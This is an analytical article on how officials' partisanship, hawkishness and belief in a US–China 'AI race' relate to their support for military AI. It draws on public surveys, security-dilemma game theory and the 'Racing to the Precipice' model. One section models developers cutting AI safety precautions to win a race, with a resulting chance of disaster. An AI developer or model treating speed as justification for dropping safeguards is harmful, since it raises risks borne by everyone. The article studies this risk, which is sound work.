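# Officials' Political Beliefs and Their Support for Military AI, Including the Belief That an "AI Race" Must Be Won

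## What is being claimed, and about whom

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces build or use. It includes software for logistics and intelligence analysis as well as weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Many of the people who decide how much military AI the United States buys, and under what rules, also believe that the country is in a broader "AI race" with China and has to win it.

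Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a version of the belief that an AI race must be won on 20 November 2026, the day after President Donald Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead in the "SI race" (SI, for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI) and that "we must stay ahead", as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times. He also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, and that this had "nothing to do with competition".

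Two months earlier, Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, had invoked the competition. According to MeriTalk, he rejected calls to slow AI development because "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", and he described how the Pentagon was putting commercial AI into intelligence, logistics and warfighting. His position does not contradict Bessent's, because Stanley used the race to argue against slowing AI development and Bessent did not apply it to the question of human control.

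The belief that an "AI race" must be won may change how much military AI an official will support, or officials who already favour military AI may find the race a convenient argument. The same question applies to party loyalty and to a general preference for military strength. "Officials" here means people who hold public office or government posts, elected or appointed, civilian or military.

### Support for which military AI?

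An official who supports using AI to read satellite images may or may not support using it in armed drones. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) classified military uses of AI by whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force and how much of the decision stays with a human. They wrote one example for each of the six resulting categories. In January 2026, the polling firm Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, how appropriate they found each use.

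| Degree of human control | Non-lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifying possible targets for later air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes from current combat data | Suggesting ways to attack during combat, from live data |
| Fully autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention |

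The top two rows are more alike than their labels suggest, because in both the software makes a recommendation and a person decides. These examples differ mostly in how much time that person has. An analyst who picks targets for a later strike can check the machine's work, but an officer in the middle of a battle may not be able to. Elsewhere, "human in the loop" often describes something stronger, a weapon that fires once a person approves.

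In every country, respondents on average supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and supported the autonomous lethal system least. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British average for that system was 3.89, the only national figure below the midpoint of 4 (the paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, apparently a slip). The example describes a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to weigh more heavily against an offensive weapon. These answers come from the public, and officials' averages could differ. The grid is still useful for studying officials, because a speech or a vote about one cell should not be read as a view on all six.

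One weapon can also belong in two cells. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's gun for shooting down incoming missiles, has both automatic modes and modes that indicate a target and wait for authorization, according to SlashGear's *Mixing AI And The Military Can Be Dangerous*. A legislator's vote to buy more of these guns therefore doesn't show which mode she would allow.

### Four claims inside the race belief

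"We must win the AI race" packs together several claims that need different evidence:

- Rivalry: another state is competing for leadership in AI.
- Stakes: whoever leads gains a large or lasting advantage.
- Winnability: one's own side can take the lead or keep it.
- Speed: speed should therefore outweigh safeguards such as testing and human approval.

The rivalry claim commits an official to the least. *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (Roll Call, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, making it in its simplest form: "America is in an AI race with China". Whether data on AI models and chips support the claim is a separate question, and even if they did, they would not show that coming second would be harmful.

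The stakes claim is that falling behind in AI would be hard to reverse. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, an analysis of 140 Chinese-language articles on military AI, includes a stark version from Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University. He argued in 2016 that a latecomer could still catch up in mechanized or networked warfare, but that with AI, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because war might not leave enough time. American politicians have the same worry, but about losing a lead. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks both spoke of China eroding the American lead, as Quaggin reported in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026). Much of the argument for urgency depends on this claim, because a short spell in second place would matter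 much less if rivals could copy each advance within months.

American and Chinese sources seem to differ on whether the race can be won. Stanley said of the American technology sector, "It's going to stay ahead." The Chinese articles show considerable admiration for American leadership in AI and focus more on catching up than on overtaking. An official who believes the rivalry is real and the stakes are high, but doubts that anyone can hold a lead for long, has a reason to prefer an agreement with the rival.

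The current Pentagon leadership has made the speed claim openly. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers that are "now treated as operational risks" and set up a team that can waive requirements not set by statute, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

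The other three claims do not by themselves show that speed should outweigh safeguards. Speed should outweigh a given safeguard only if that safeguard causes enough delay to change who leads, and only if a faulty system in the field does less damage than a sound one that arrives late. A large lead can even support the opposite conclusion, because the leader can use some of that time for testing.

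Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, accepts the race but rejects the speed claim. When she introduced her AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, she said that "we must win the AI race against China" and that winning it required limits on AI in the Defense Department, according to her office. According to the CBS News article *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, the bill would bar the department from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorization, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. The weapons restriction covers only the lethal autonomous cell of the grid. The bill would still let the Pentagon use AI to find supply routes and suggest targets.

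A press release cannot show whether Slotkin believes the line about the race or adds it to make the limits more acceptable. Either way, the two positions are compatible, and Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi agreement also combines them. His account is weak evidence of a firm commitment, because the two governments left the agreement out of their written statements, as VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and his ban on autonomy for "major" military actions does not define "major". In China, the writers Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption of AI could bring their armed forces "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such caution is rare among the 140 articles.

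### How the race idea entered policy

The idea grew in both countries as each watched the other. Chinese defence writers showed little interest in military AI until 2015. Many of them read the "Third Offset" strategy, which US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in late 2014, as a plan to use AI to keep the American military ahead of China and Russia. In 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and the White House published two papers on AI. Chinese strategists took the papers as a sign that Washington was turning AI into a national strategy.

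China's State Council responded in July 2017 with the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country an AI superpower by 2030 and listed military command, decision-making and defence equipment among AI's uses. Some foreign analysts found the plan so similar to the American papers that they described China as carrying out America's strategy.

By 2018, the US Congress had created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and they urged the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Biden administration later restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* attributes those restrictions partly to the American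 story that China was winning, while Chinese writers described their own country as behind.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Cruz strongly supported the plan, and Roll Call quoted the plan's aim to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", so the document combined the rivalry claim with something close to the speed claim. The Department of War (2026) brought this language into military policy on 9 January, in an AI strategy memorandum that opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

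This history gives some support to the view that talk of a race encourages more of it, since Chinese strategists treated American plans as grounds for urgency and Americans then did the same with China's. The evidence on the Chinese side is skewed, however. The 140 articles are those in a large academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and people who write such articles tend to believe in the technology. Many of the authors are officers or defence engineers, but their published views are not the official position of the Chinese military.

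### What "political bias" can mean

A critic who says that political bias drives support for military AI may mean any of three things, only one of which is a fault in reasoning.

The critic may mean a partisan gap, a difference in support between adherents of different parties. American politicians of both parties often sound alike when they talk about winning the AI race. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, jointly introduced a resolution in November 2025 on keeping America's dominance in AI, and Coons said that the country's prosperity and safety rest "on our ability to win the AI race" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). At a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties again backed keeping the lead, as Quaggin reported in *US lawmakers warn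 next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026). These few statements don't measure how common the belief is in either party, but they suggest looking for a partisan gap over safeguards, where Slotkin and Hegseth plainly differ. Finding a gap would not show which party is mistaken, because the two sides may weigh the same risks differently.

Hawkishness is a general readiness to rely on military force in disputes between states, and people in different parties can share it. Jungherr and colleagues measured it with four statements, including that war is sometimes necessary to protect the country's interests and that military force is never justified (scored in reverse). With other attitudes held constant, each additional point on the hawkishness scale was associated with 0.17 points more support for military AI, and each additional point of belief in AI's benefits for society with 0.45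 points more. If those slopes hold across the whole scale, support would be about one point higher among the most hawkish respondents than among the most dovish, and 2.7 points higher among those most optimistic about AI's benefits than among the most pessimistic.

Hawkishness also differs from the race belief. A hawk may think China is too far behind to race against, and a dove may want a treaty because they fear that China will pull ahead. It is not an error to be a hawk. Someone who supports military AI because they think strong forces deter war is reasoning consistently from a premise that others dispute.

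Motivated reasoning is the error of weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one already favours. An official reasons this way if she accepts a weak report of Chinese progress because it helps the case for a programme she wants, but would have criticised an equally weak report that hurt her case. Doves can do it too, by dismissing good evidence of a rival's progress because it would justify more weapons. Disagreement between two officials therefore doesn't prove that either is engaged in motivated reasoning. To test for it, a researcher has to hold the evidence fixed and change only what it implies for the official's side. For instance, the researcher could give two matched groups of officials the same test results for a drone, but tell each group that a different party's administration sponsored it. If the groups then judge the test itself differently, the quality of the evidence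 cannot be the reason.

### Whose beliefs researchers have measured

Researchers have surveyed local officials, national security practitioners, military officers and the public. Each group differs from the people who make decisions about military AI. Local officials answer to voters, but they do not buy weapons. Many practitioners have never held office, although they know the subject. Officers may have to fight with AI systems, but civilians above them set the policy.

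Members of Congress, ministers and senior appointees approve the funding and sign the orders, but few studies have tested them directly. A good study would ask the same serving officials about each of the four claims separately and about their support for each cell of the grid. Ideally, it would also vary what they heard about a rival's programme before they answered. Jungherr and colleagues covered all six cells and hawkishness in their nine-country survey, but they questioned the public, and their models of support include no measure of the race belief.

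Jungherr and colleagues' closest result is that people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Some respondents may have reasoned that rivals will build the technology anyway, which would reflect the race belief. Or they may simply have seen AI as powerful, for good and ill. The researchers say that a survey taken at a single moment cannot separate these explanations.

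Much of the available evidence about serving national officials is what they say and do in public. A speech shows which argument a politician expects to persuade an audience. A vote or a signed order usually has greater consequences for the politician, so it is stronger evidence of belief. But party discipline and jobs in the home district also influence these decisions, and one defence bill can cover every cell of the grid at once.

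## Theory: how belief in a race could change support

The belief that China is racing to build military AI gives an official a reason to want more of it only when combined with her view of what would happen if both countries built it, if neither did, or if only one did. Arms race theorists have worked out when a belief about a rival should change a state's choice, and psychologists have studied why officials might hold such a belief on weak evidence.

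### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own protection often makes other states less safe, and they may arm in turn. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this problem, the security dilemma, with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid another country's coast or isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

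Jervis compared the problem to Rousseau's story of the Stag Hunt. A group of hunters will eat well if they all help to trap a stag. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but will chase a rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. For states, trapping the stag corresponds to mutual restraint, and chasing the rabbit to arming.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a certain autonomous weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of the states. The ranking of the outcomes comes from Jervis, and the numbers are only illustrative.

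| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Own state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Own state builds | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability an official assigns to the rival building. Restraint is worth 4(1 − p), because its value is 4 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival builds. Building is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Restraint is better only if p is below 1/3. An official who puts the chance at 20 percent should therefore oppose the weapon, and one who puts it at 50 percent should support it, even though both assign the same value to each outcome.

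Another official might value building alone at 3.7 instead of 3, perhaps because she sees more advantage in being able to coerce the rival. Her threshold falls to about 0.13, so she supports the weapon even if she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that China will build it. She disagrees with the weapon's opponent because she places a higher value on building alone, even though they agree about what China will probably do.

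The stakes claim, that falling behind would be disastrous, lowers the value of restraining when the rival does not. If that value is −2 instead of 0, the original threshold of 1/3 falls to 1/5. Americans who wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued along these lines: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the country had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead.

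Jervis made a similar distinction between how threatening a rival looks and how much a state will sacrifice for extra security. After the First World War, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did and, in the first years, was also willing to sacrifice more for its security. An observer therefore could not tell from France's large army alone how much each factor contributed. Nor can an observer tell from an official's vote for military AI alone how much it reflects the perceived threat and how much a willingness to sacrifice for security.

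Some arguments for building leave out the possibility of mutual restraint. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but not if neither did. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis. Deleting the 4 from the table creates the same bias by making building the obvious choice. An official who assumes the rival will build makes this deletion. She may be right, but she needs evidence that it will.

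Talking about a race can also make one more likely. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them a reason to doubt him. Chinese officials facing the payoffs in the table would hold back if they put the chance of an American build-up at 30 percent, but they would build if American speeches raised their estimate to 40 percent. The speakers could then cite the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right.

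Jervis thought the danger was greatest when leaders assume that a rival knows their intentions are defensive. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no one pursues. On that reasoning, the Soviet Union would object only if it had aggressive plans. But leaders can also allow too much for a rival's fears. Jervis argued that British leaders, anxious to avoid a needless conflict, treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances and so helped bring on disaster.

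The security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell each other's defensive forces from offensive ones, according to the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. That distinction may be hard to draw with military AI. The same target-finding software could guide a ship's defences or an attack drone, and a rival learns little about the software from photographs of the ship.

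### When the belief makes no difference, or reduces support

In the Stag Hunt, each state likes mutual restraint best. Some officials may instead prefer that only their own state have the weapon. If building alone is worth 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Building is worth 5 − 3p and restraint 4 − 4p, so building is better at every value of p. An official with these preferences supports the weapon whether or not she thinks the rival is building it, so persuading her that there is no race would not change her vote, even if she talks about the race constantly.

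Repetition can change this result. Jervis pointed out that if the states expect to play the game indefinitely, each may accept limits on itself in return for limits on the other. Inspections help because they reveal cheating early, and agreements that proceed in small steps help because a state that is cheated at one step loses little.

The race belief can even reduce support. Suppose an official thinks that two hastily fielded autonomous systems facing each other could start a war by accident, and that this would be worse than being the only side without them. She might value building alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, restraining alone at 1 and mutual building at 0, which makes this a game of Chicken. Restraint is now better if p, the probability that the rival builds, is *above* 1/2, so she should want to build less as she becomes surer that the rival will.

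In Chicken, however, each side gains by convincing the other that it will never back down. An official might therefore announce that her country will do whatever it takes to win the race, hoping that the rival will give up. Her announcement would be part of her bargaining strategy and might not reflect her estimate of p at all.

### Racing with a dangerous technology

In these games, building is a yes-or-no decision, but much of the argument over military AI is about how carefully to build, which is the subject of the speed claim. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

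Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

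A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

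They solved the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster with two teams:

| Maximum skill (μ) | Enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer because teams mind losing less. Wide differences in skill between teams also make it safer, because dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which is rarely enough to close a large gap.

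A team's knowledge of skill levels also affects how much it cuts safety. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety improves its odds a little but risks ruining a win it might have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, so it cuts more. But a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker, and both teams are seldom weak when skill varies widely.

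When all skills are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the other team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a lead of 0.8 produces a 20 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 produces a 90 percent chance. Close races are therefore dangerous even when both teams are strong, and close races between strong teams are more common than races in which both teams are weak. Armstrong and colleagues noted the exception in the bottom row of the table. When enmity is low and skill varies little, knowing everyone's position is safer than knowing only one's own.

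The model suggests that officials would find "China is just behind us" a stronger argument for cutting tests than "China is far behind us", and that a mistaken belief can have the same effect as a true one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the American government put developing the atomic bomb ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about German progress. They cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

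Emery-Xu and colleagues also criticised the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so they added a measure of "decisiveness", which sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. In their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, about 65 percent when it is 6, and over 99 percent when it is 50. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by sacrificing safety, so it has less reason to do so.

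In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6, and is safer below that level. An official who wants to waive a test therefore needs to show that the time saved would probably decide the winner, not just that the race is close.

The historical support for the model is suggestive. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the space race, in which a public Soviet launch spurred the United States, a close competitor, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race with its rivals. They chose these cases as illustrations, and the space race example shows that the United States sped up but not how much safety it gave up.

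The models also fit some kinds of military AI better than others. Their assumption of a shared disaster is reasonable for an accidental war between nuclear powers, but it fits poorly with faulty logistics software, which mainly hurts the armed force that uses it. If a rival's failures hurt only the rival, a state has less to fear from letting the rival field an unreliable system first, and so has less reason to race.

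Later work also considers how hostile the rivals are and the size of the gap between them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind will delay using a risky technology until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of that work as finding that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. In that case, a large American lead would be less reassuring than it looks. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a bargain in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a bargain would give officials who believe in the race something to support besides a faster programme.

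### Biases that favour hawks

Game theorists usually take an official's estimate of p as given. In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argued that ordinary errors of judgement push such estimates in one direction. In their example, a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove will tend to find the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments deserve.

One relevant bias is the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what other people do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In one experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Readers inferred that the writers believed what they wrote, even when told that the writers had been assigned a side. An American official might make the same mistake about a Chinese AI programme by reading it as evidence of aggression when it is partly a response to American plans.

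The error is also hard to correct. People tend to attribute an adversary's hostile acts to character and its friendly acts to pressure, so neither improves their opinion of the adversary. Kahneman and Renshon cite interviews with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria that showed this pattern. They also discuss "reactive devaluation", or thinking less of an offer because a rival made it. Officials who see China as a rival could discount a Chinese proposal to limit autonomous weapons before studying its terms.

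Other biases, such as overconfidence, have a less certain effect on a technology race. People tend to overrate their own abilities. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Overconfidence can make a war look winnable, but it could also lead an official to believe that her country's lead is safe and that it need not hurry.

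Kahneman and Renshon acknowledged that most of the experiments behind their list of biases did not involve conflict, and that no one can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. A suspicious reading of a rival's intentions may also be correct, as it would have been of Hitler's in the 1930s. Because their argument concerns errors that most people share, it could explain why officials as a whole lean towards suspicion, but not why one official is more hawkish than another.

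Governments usually make large decisions in groups, but groups may not correct their members' biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer and colleagues, 2022) describes three large experiments in which groups were as biased as individuals. The biases tested included reactive devaluation and a willingness to gamble to avoid losses. Neither giving a group a hierarchy nor letting its members decide as equals made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones and slightly more likely to disagree. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said the work challenged "the idea of groups as a panacea", according to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022).

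The closest evidence on real officials comes from the Cold War. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used a machine-learning model and biographical details to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice, and presidents made more confrontational choices when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own outlook.

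So an adviser's outlook can influence policy through discussion. But these meetings dealt with foreign policy, from diplomatic cooperation to armed conflict, which is quite different from the rules for testing an AI system. The researchers also measured hawkishness indirectly, by inferring it from people's backgrounds and careers.

### Motivated reasoning and party cues

In the worked game, p and the value of each outcome are separate numbers, but with motivated reasoning, an official's estimate of p rises with how much she wants the weapon. In a survey, people who believe in the race would then be more likely to support the weapon, even though the belief had not produced the support. Jost and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one reason why hawkish leaders might listen to hawkish advisers and discount dovish ones, and why dovish leaders might do the opposite.

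A party cue is a signal of where one's party stands, such as a president's speech or the way party leaders vote. A legislator who has no time to study a weapons programme can follow colleagues she trusts, even if she has no view about China. This can be a sensible shortcut, and it may also protect her career.

Cues should produce a partisan gap only where party leaders disagree. If leaders of both parties talk about beating China but disagree about safeguards, cues could spread the race belief through both parties and still divide them over safeguards. The experiment that would reveal motivated reasoning, which keeps the test results the same and changes the sponsoring party, could also reveal cues. If legislators' support changes but their assessment of the test results does not, they are probably following a cue. Cues explain less about presidents and committee chairs, because they send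 the cues.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey of national officials found that those who believed most strongly in an AI race also supported military AI most strongly. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something the others do not.

| Explanation | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Belief in the race raises support for military AI. | Officials who learn that the rival has slowed down become less supportive, although nothing else has changed. |
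| Hawkishness produces both the belief and the support. | Among equally hawkish officials, those who believe in the race are no more supportive than those who do not. |
| Officials who already want military AI adopt race talk to justify it. | Officials who learn that a weapon works badly lose interest in it and then also talk less about a race. |
| Office and budget interests produce both. | The same person's support and race talk both change after a move to a job with different budget interests. |

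The most direct test of whether belief raises support is an experiment that varies what officials hear about the rival, but even that could mislead. In the worked game, new information changes an official's decision only if it moves p across the threshold, and it never changes the decision of an official with prisoner's dilemma preferences. A small average effect could therefore hide a large effect on a few undecided officials, who might decide a close vote.

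Hawkishness is difficult to rule out because surveys measure it imperfectly. If a questionnaire misses part of what makes someone a hawk, the race belief may appear to affect support only because it is correlated with the missing part. Hawkishness may also raise support through the belief. A hawk who expects the worst of China will set p high and support building for that reason, in which case both explanations are true. Jungherr and colleagues found that more hawkish members of the public were somewhat more supportive of military AI, which fits either account.

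Timing and private records could help show whether officials use race talk to justify support they already had for other reasons. If an official supported a programme for years and began to mention China only when the programme's budget was in danger, belief in a race was probably not her original reason for supporting it. Internal memos in which she gave other reasons would strengthen that conclusion. The timing would be weaker evidence if she had recently received new intelligence about China.

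The office explanation, that officials' positions depend on the offices they hold, has a long history in political science. Jervis noted that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make a state value arms for their own sake, which raises the payoff for building in the worked game. Jost and colleagues found that advisers' offices alone did not explain their views. That counts against a purely institutional account of decisions about force, but budget interests may matter more in decisions about which systems to buy.

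Following officials from job to job is also an imperfect test, because a new post often brings new information. A senator who joins the Armed Services Committee may gain both a stake in defence contracts and access to secret briefings on China. If she then becomes more supportive of military AI, either could be the cause. A better test would compare an official's support for two similar AI programmes, one run by the official's own agency and the other by a different agency. The official's knowledge of China bears equally on both, so a strong preference for the home agency's programme would suggest a budgetary motive.

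## Surveys of elected local and state officials

CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls elected officials in American local and state government, has run two surveys that touch on AI and war. Both reached county, city and township officials, but not state legislators. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) used the October 2020 survey and found Republican officials more supportive than Democrats of using AI in military force. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used the other survey, which ran in 2022 and again in 2023, and found that most local officials expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely.

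Neither team included a measure of the belief that an "AI race" must be won in its statistical models. The surveys can therefore show where politicians of different parties disagree about AI, but not whether that belief changes what they support.

### Support for nine uses of AI

Horowitz and Kahn received answers from 690 officials, 555 of whom finished the questionnaire. They weighted the answers to make the sample resemble local officials across the country, and got similar results without the weights. The average respondent was between 55 and 60 years old. CivicPulse promised confidentiality, so the officials had less reason than a politician giving a speech to say what their party or voters wanted to hear.

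The officials rated nine uses of AI on a scale from "very unsupportive" to "very supportive", or chose "no opinion". Net support in the table is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. The last column shows which party's officials were more supportive, if the difference was statistically significant.

| Use of AI | Net support | More supportive party |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 | No significant difference |
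| Surveillance of military targets | +38 | No significant difference |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 | Republicans |
| Responding to 911 calls | +18 | Democrats |
| Decisions about the transplant list | Below zero | Democrats |
| Use of military force | −12 | Republicans |
| Choosing and promoting local officials | −25 | No significant difference |
| General monitoring of civilians | −27 | No significant difference |
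| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 | No significant difference |

Net support was 50 points lower for AI in the use of force than for AI that monitors military targets, a difference that a general question about "military AI" would not have measured. Horowitz and Kahn note that surveys of AI experts and the general public show a similar gap.

"Use of military force" could mean anything in the lethal column of the grid used by Jungherr and colleagues, from software that suggests targets to a weapon that fires on its own. Two officials who agree about both systems might therefore answer differently, one in support because they pictured a commander consulting a computer and the other in opposition because they pictured an unsupervised drone. Surveillance of military targets is also hard to place in the grid, because armed forces often watch a target in order to strike it.

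Horowitz and Kahn were not surprised that the officials disliked the use of AI to choose and promote local officials. They attributed this to bureaucratic politics, the tendency of officials to defend the interests of their own offices. Few local officials have a comparable stake in how the armed forces use AI.

### The party gap over military force

Horowitz and Kahn used regression to estimate how support for each use varied with party, controlling for characteristics including sex, age, race, education, experience with AI and some facts about the official's area. They also controlled for whether the official put information gathering ahead of privacy and how much the official worried about bias in algorithms.

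Among the nine uses, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of AI for watching criminal suspects and using military force, while Democrats were more supportive of AI for transplant lists and emergency calls. Republicans were also less supportive of self-driving cars and less likely to report using AI themselves. Their greater support for AI in military force therefore probably reflected their views of force more than their views of AI.

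Hawkishness could explain that pattern if Republican officials were more hawkish than Democratic ones, but Horowitz and Kahn's models do not include it, so they cannot separate its effect from that of party loyalty. Donald Trump was also president in October 2020, so some Republicans may have trusted a Republican commander-in-chief with AI, and some Democrats may have distrusted him with it. Repeating the question under a Democratic president would help to distinguish this explanation from hawkishness, because a party difference in hawkishness should not reverse when the presidency changes parties.

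The statistical evidence for the gap is modest. Horowitz and Kahn counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.10, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05. At that threshold, a test will show a significant difference about one time in ten even when the parties don't actually differ. Over nine independent tests, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 61 percent, but the chance of four or more is below 1 percent. These tests are not independent, because the same people answered all nine questions. Four significant differences out of nine still suggest that party matters for at least some uses of AI, but the result for military force alone is much less certain.

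The article also does not show that party matters more for military force than for military surveillance. Two differences of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold, and the article's table has check marks instead of coefficients, so a reader cannot tell how large either party difference was.

The model for military force includes 419 officials and the one for military surveillance includes 430, each roughly three-fifths of the original sample. Some of the others had not finished the survey, and some may have chosen "no opinion". To check whether dropouts had distorted the findings, Horowitz and Kahn reran their analysis with only the officials who had rated all nine uses. The results held up for self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but the check did not cover the two military uses.

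Attitudes to privacy and bias predicted support more consistently than party did. Concern about algorithmic bias significantly predicted support for all nine uses, and the preference for information gathering over privacy did so for all but disaster planning. Horowitz and Kahn describe experience with AI as the most consistent driver of support, but in their table it is significant for only five uses. Those five include military surveillance but not the use of military force, so there is no clear sign that officials who used AI more were more comfortable with AI in lethal decisions.

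Views on privacy predict support for AI in military force, which is odd because privacy has little to do with a battlefield. Officials who put information gathering ahead of privacy may generally trust the police and the armed forces more. If so, this attitude overlaps with hawkishness, and holding it constant removes part of the difference between a typical Republican and a typical Democrat. The full difference between the parties would then be larger than the one Horowitz and Kahn tested.

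### Shared expectations of war

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected local officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months before and six months after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse drew both samples at random from its list of officials in places with more than 1,000 residents. The samples contained different people, so the results can show changes in average opinion but not whether individual officials changed their views. Republicans made up 57 percent of the combined sample and Democrats 36 percent.

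The researchers asked officials what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050. Fifty-six percent expected it to increase the probability of a great-power war, and 49 percent expected more international conflicts. On the question about great-power war, 24 percent answered "I don't know", which leaves about a fifth who expected no change or a lower risk. Hatz and colleagues also write that this group of questions had no "I don't know" option, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

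An official who expects AI to make war more likely may want more military AI or, as in the game of Chicken, less of it. The question was also about AI in general, so some officials may have been thinking of economic upheaval or misinformation rather than weapons.

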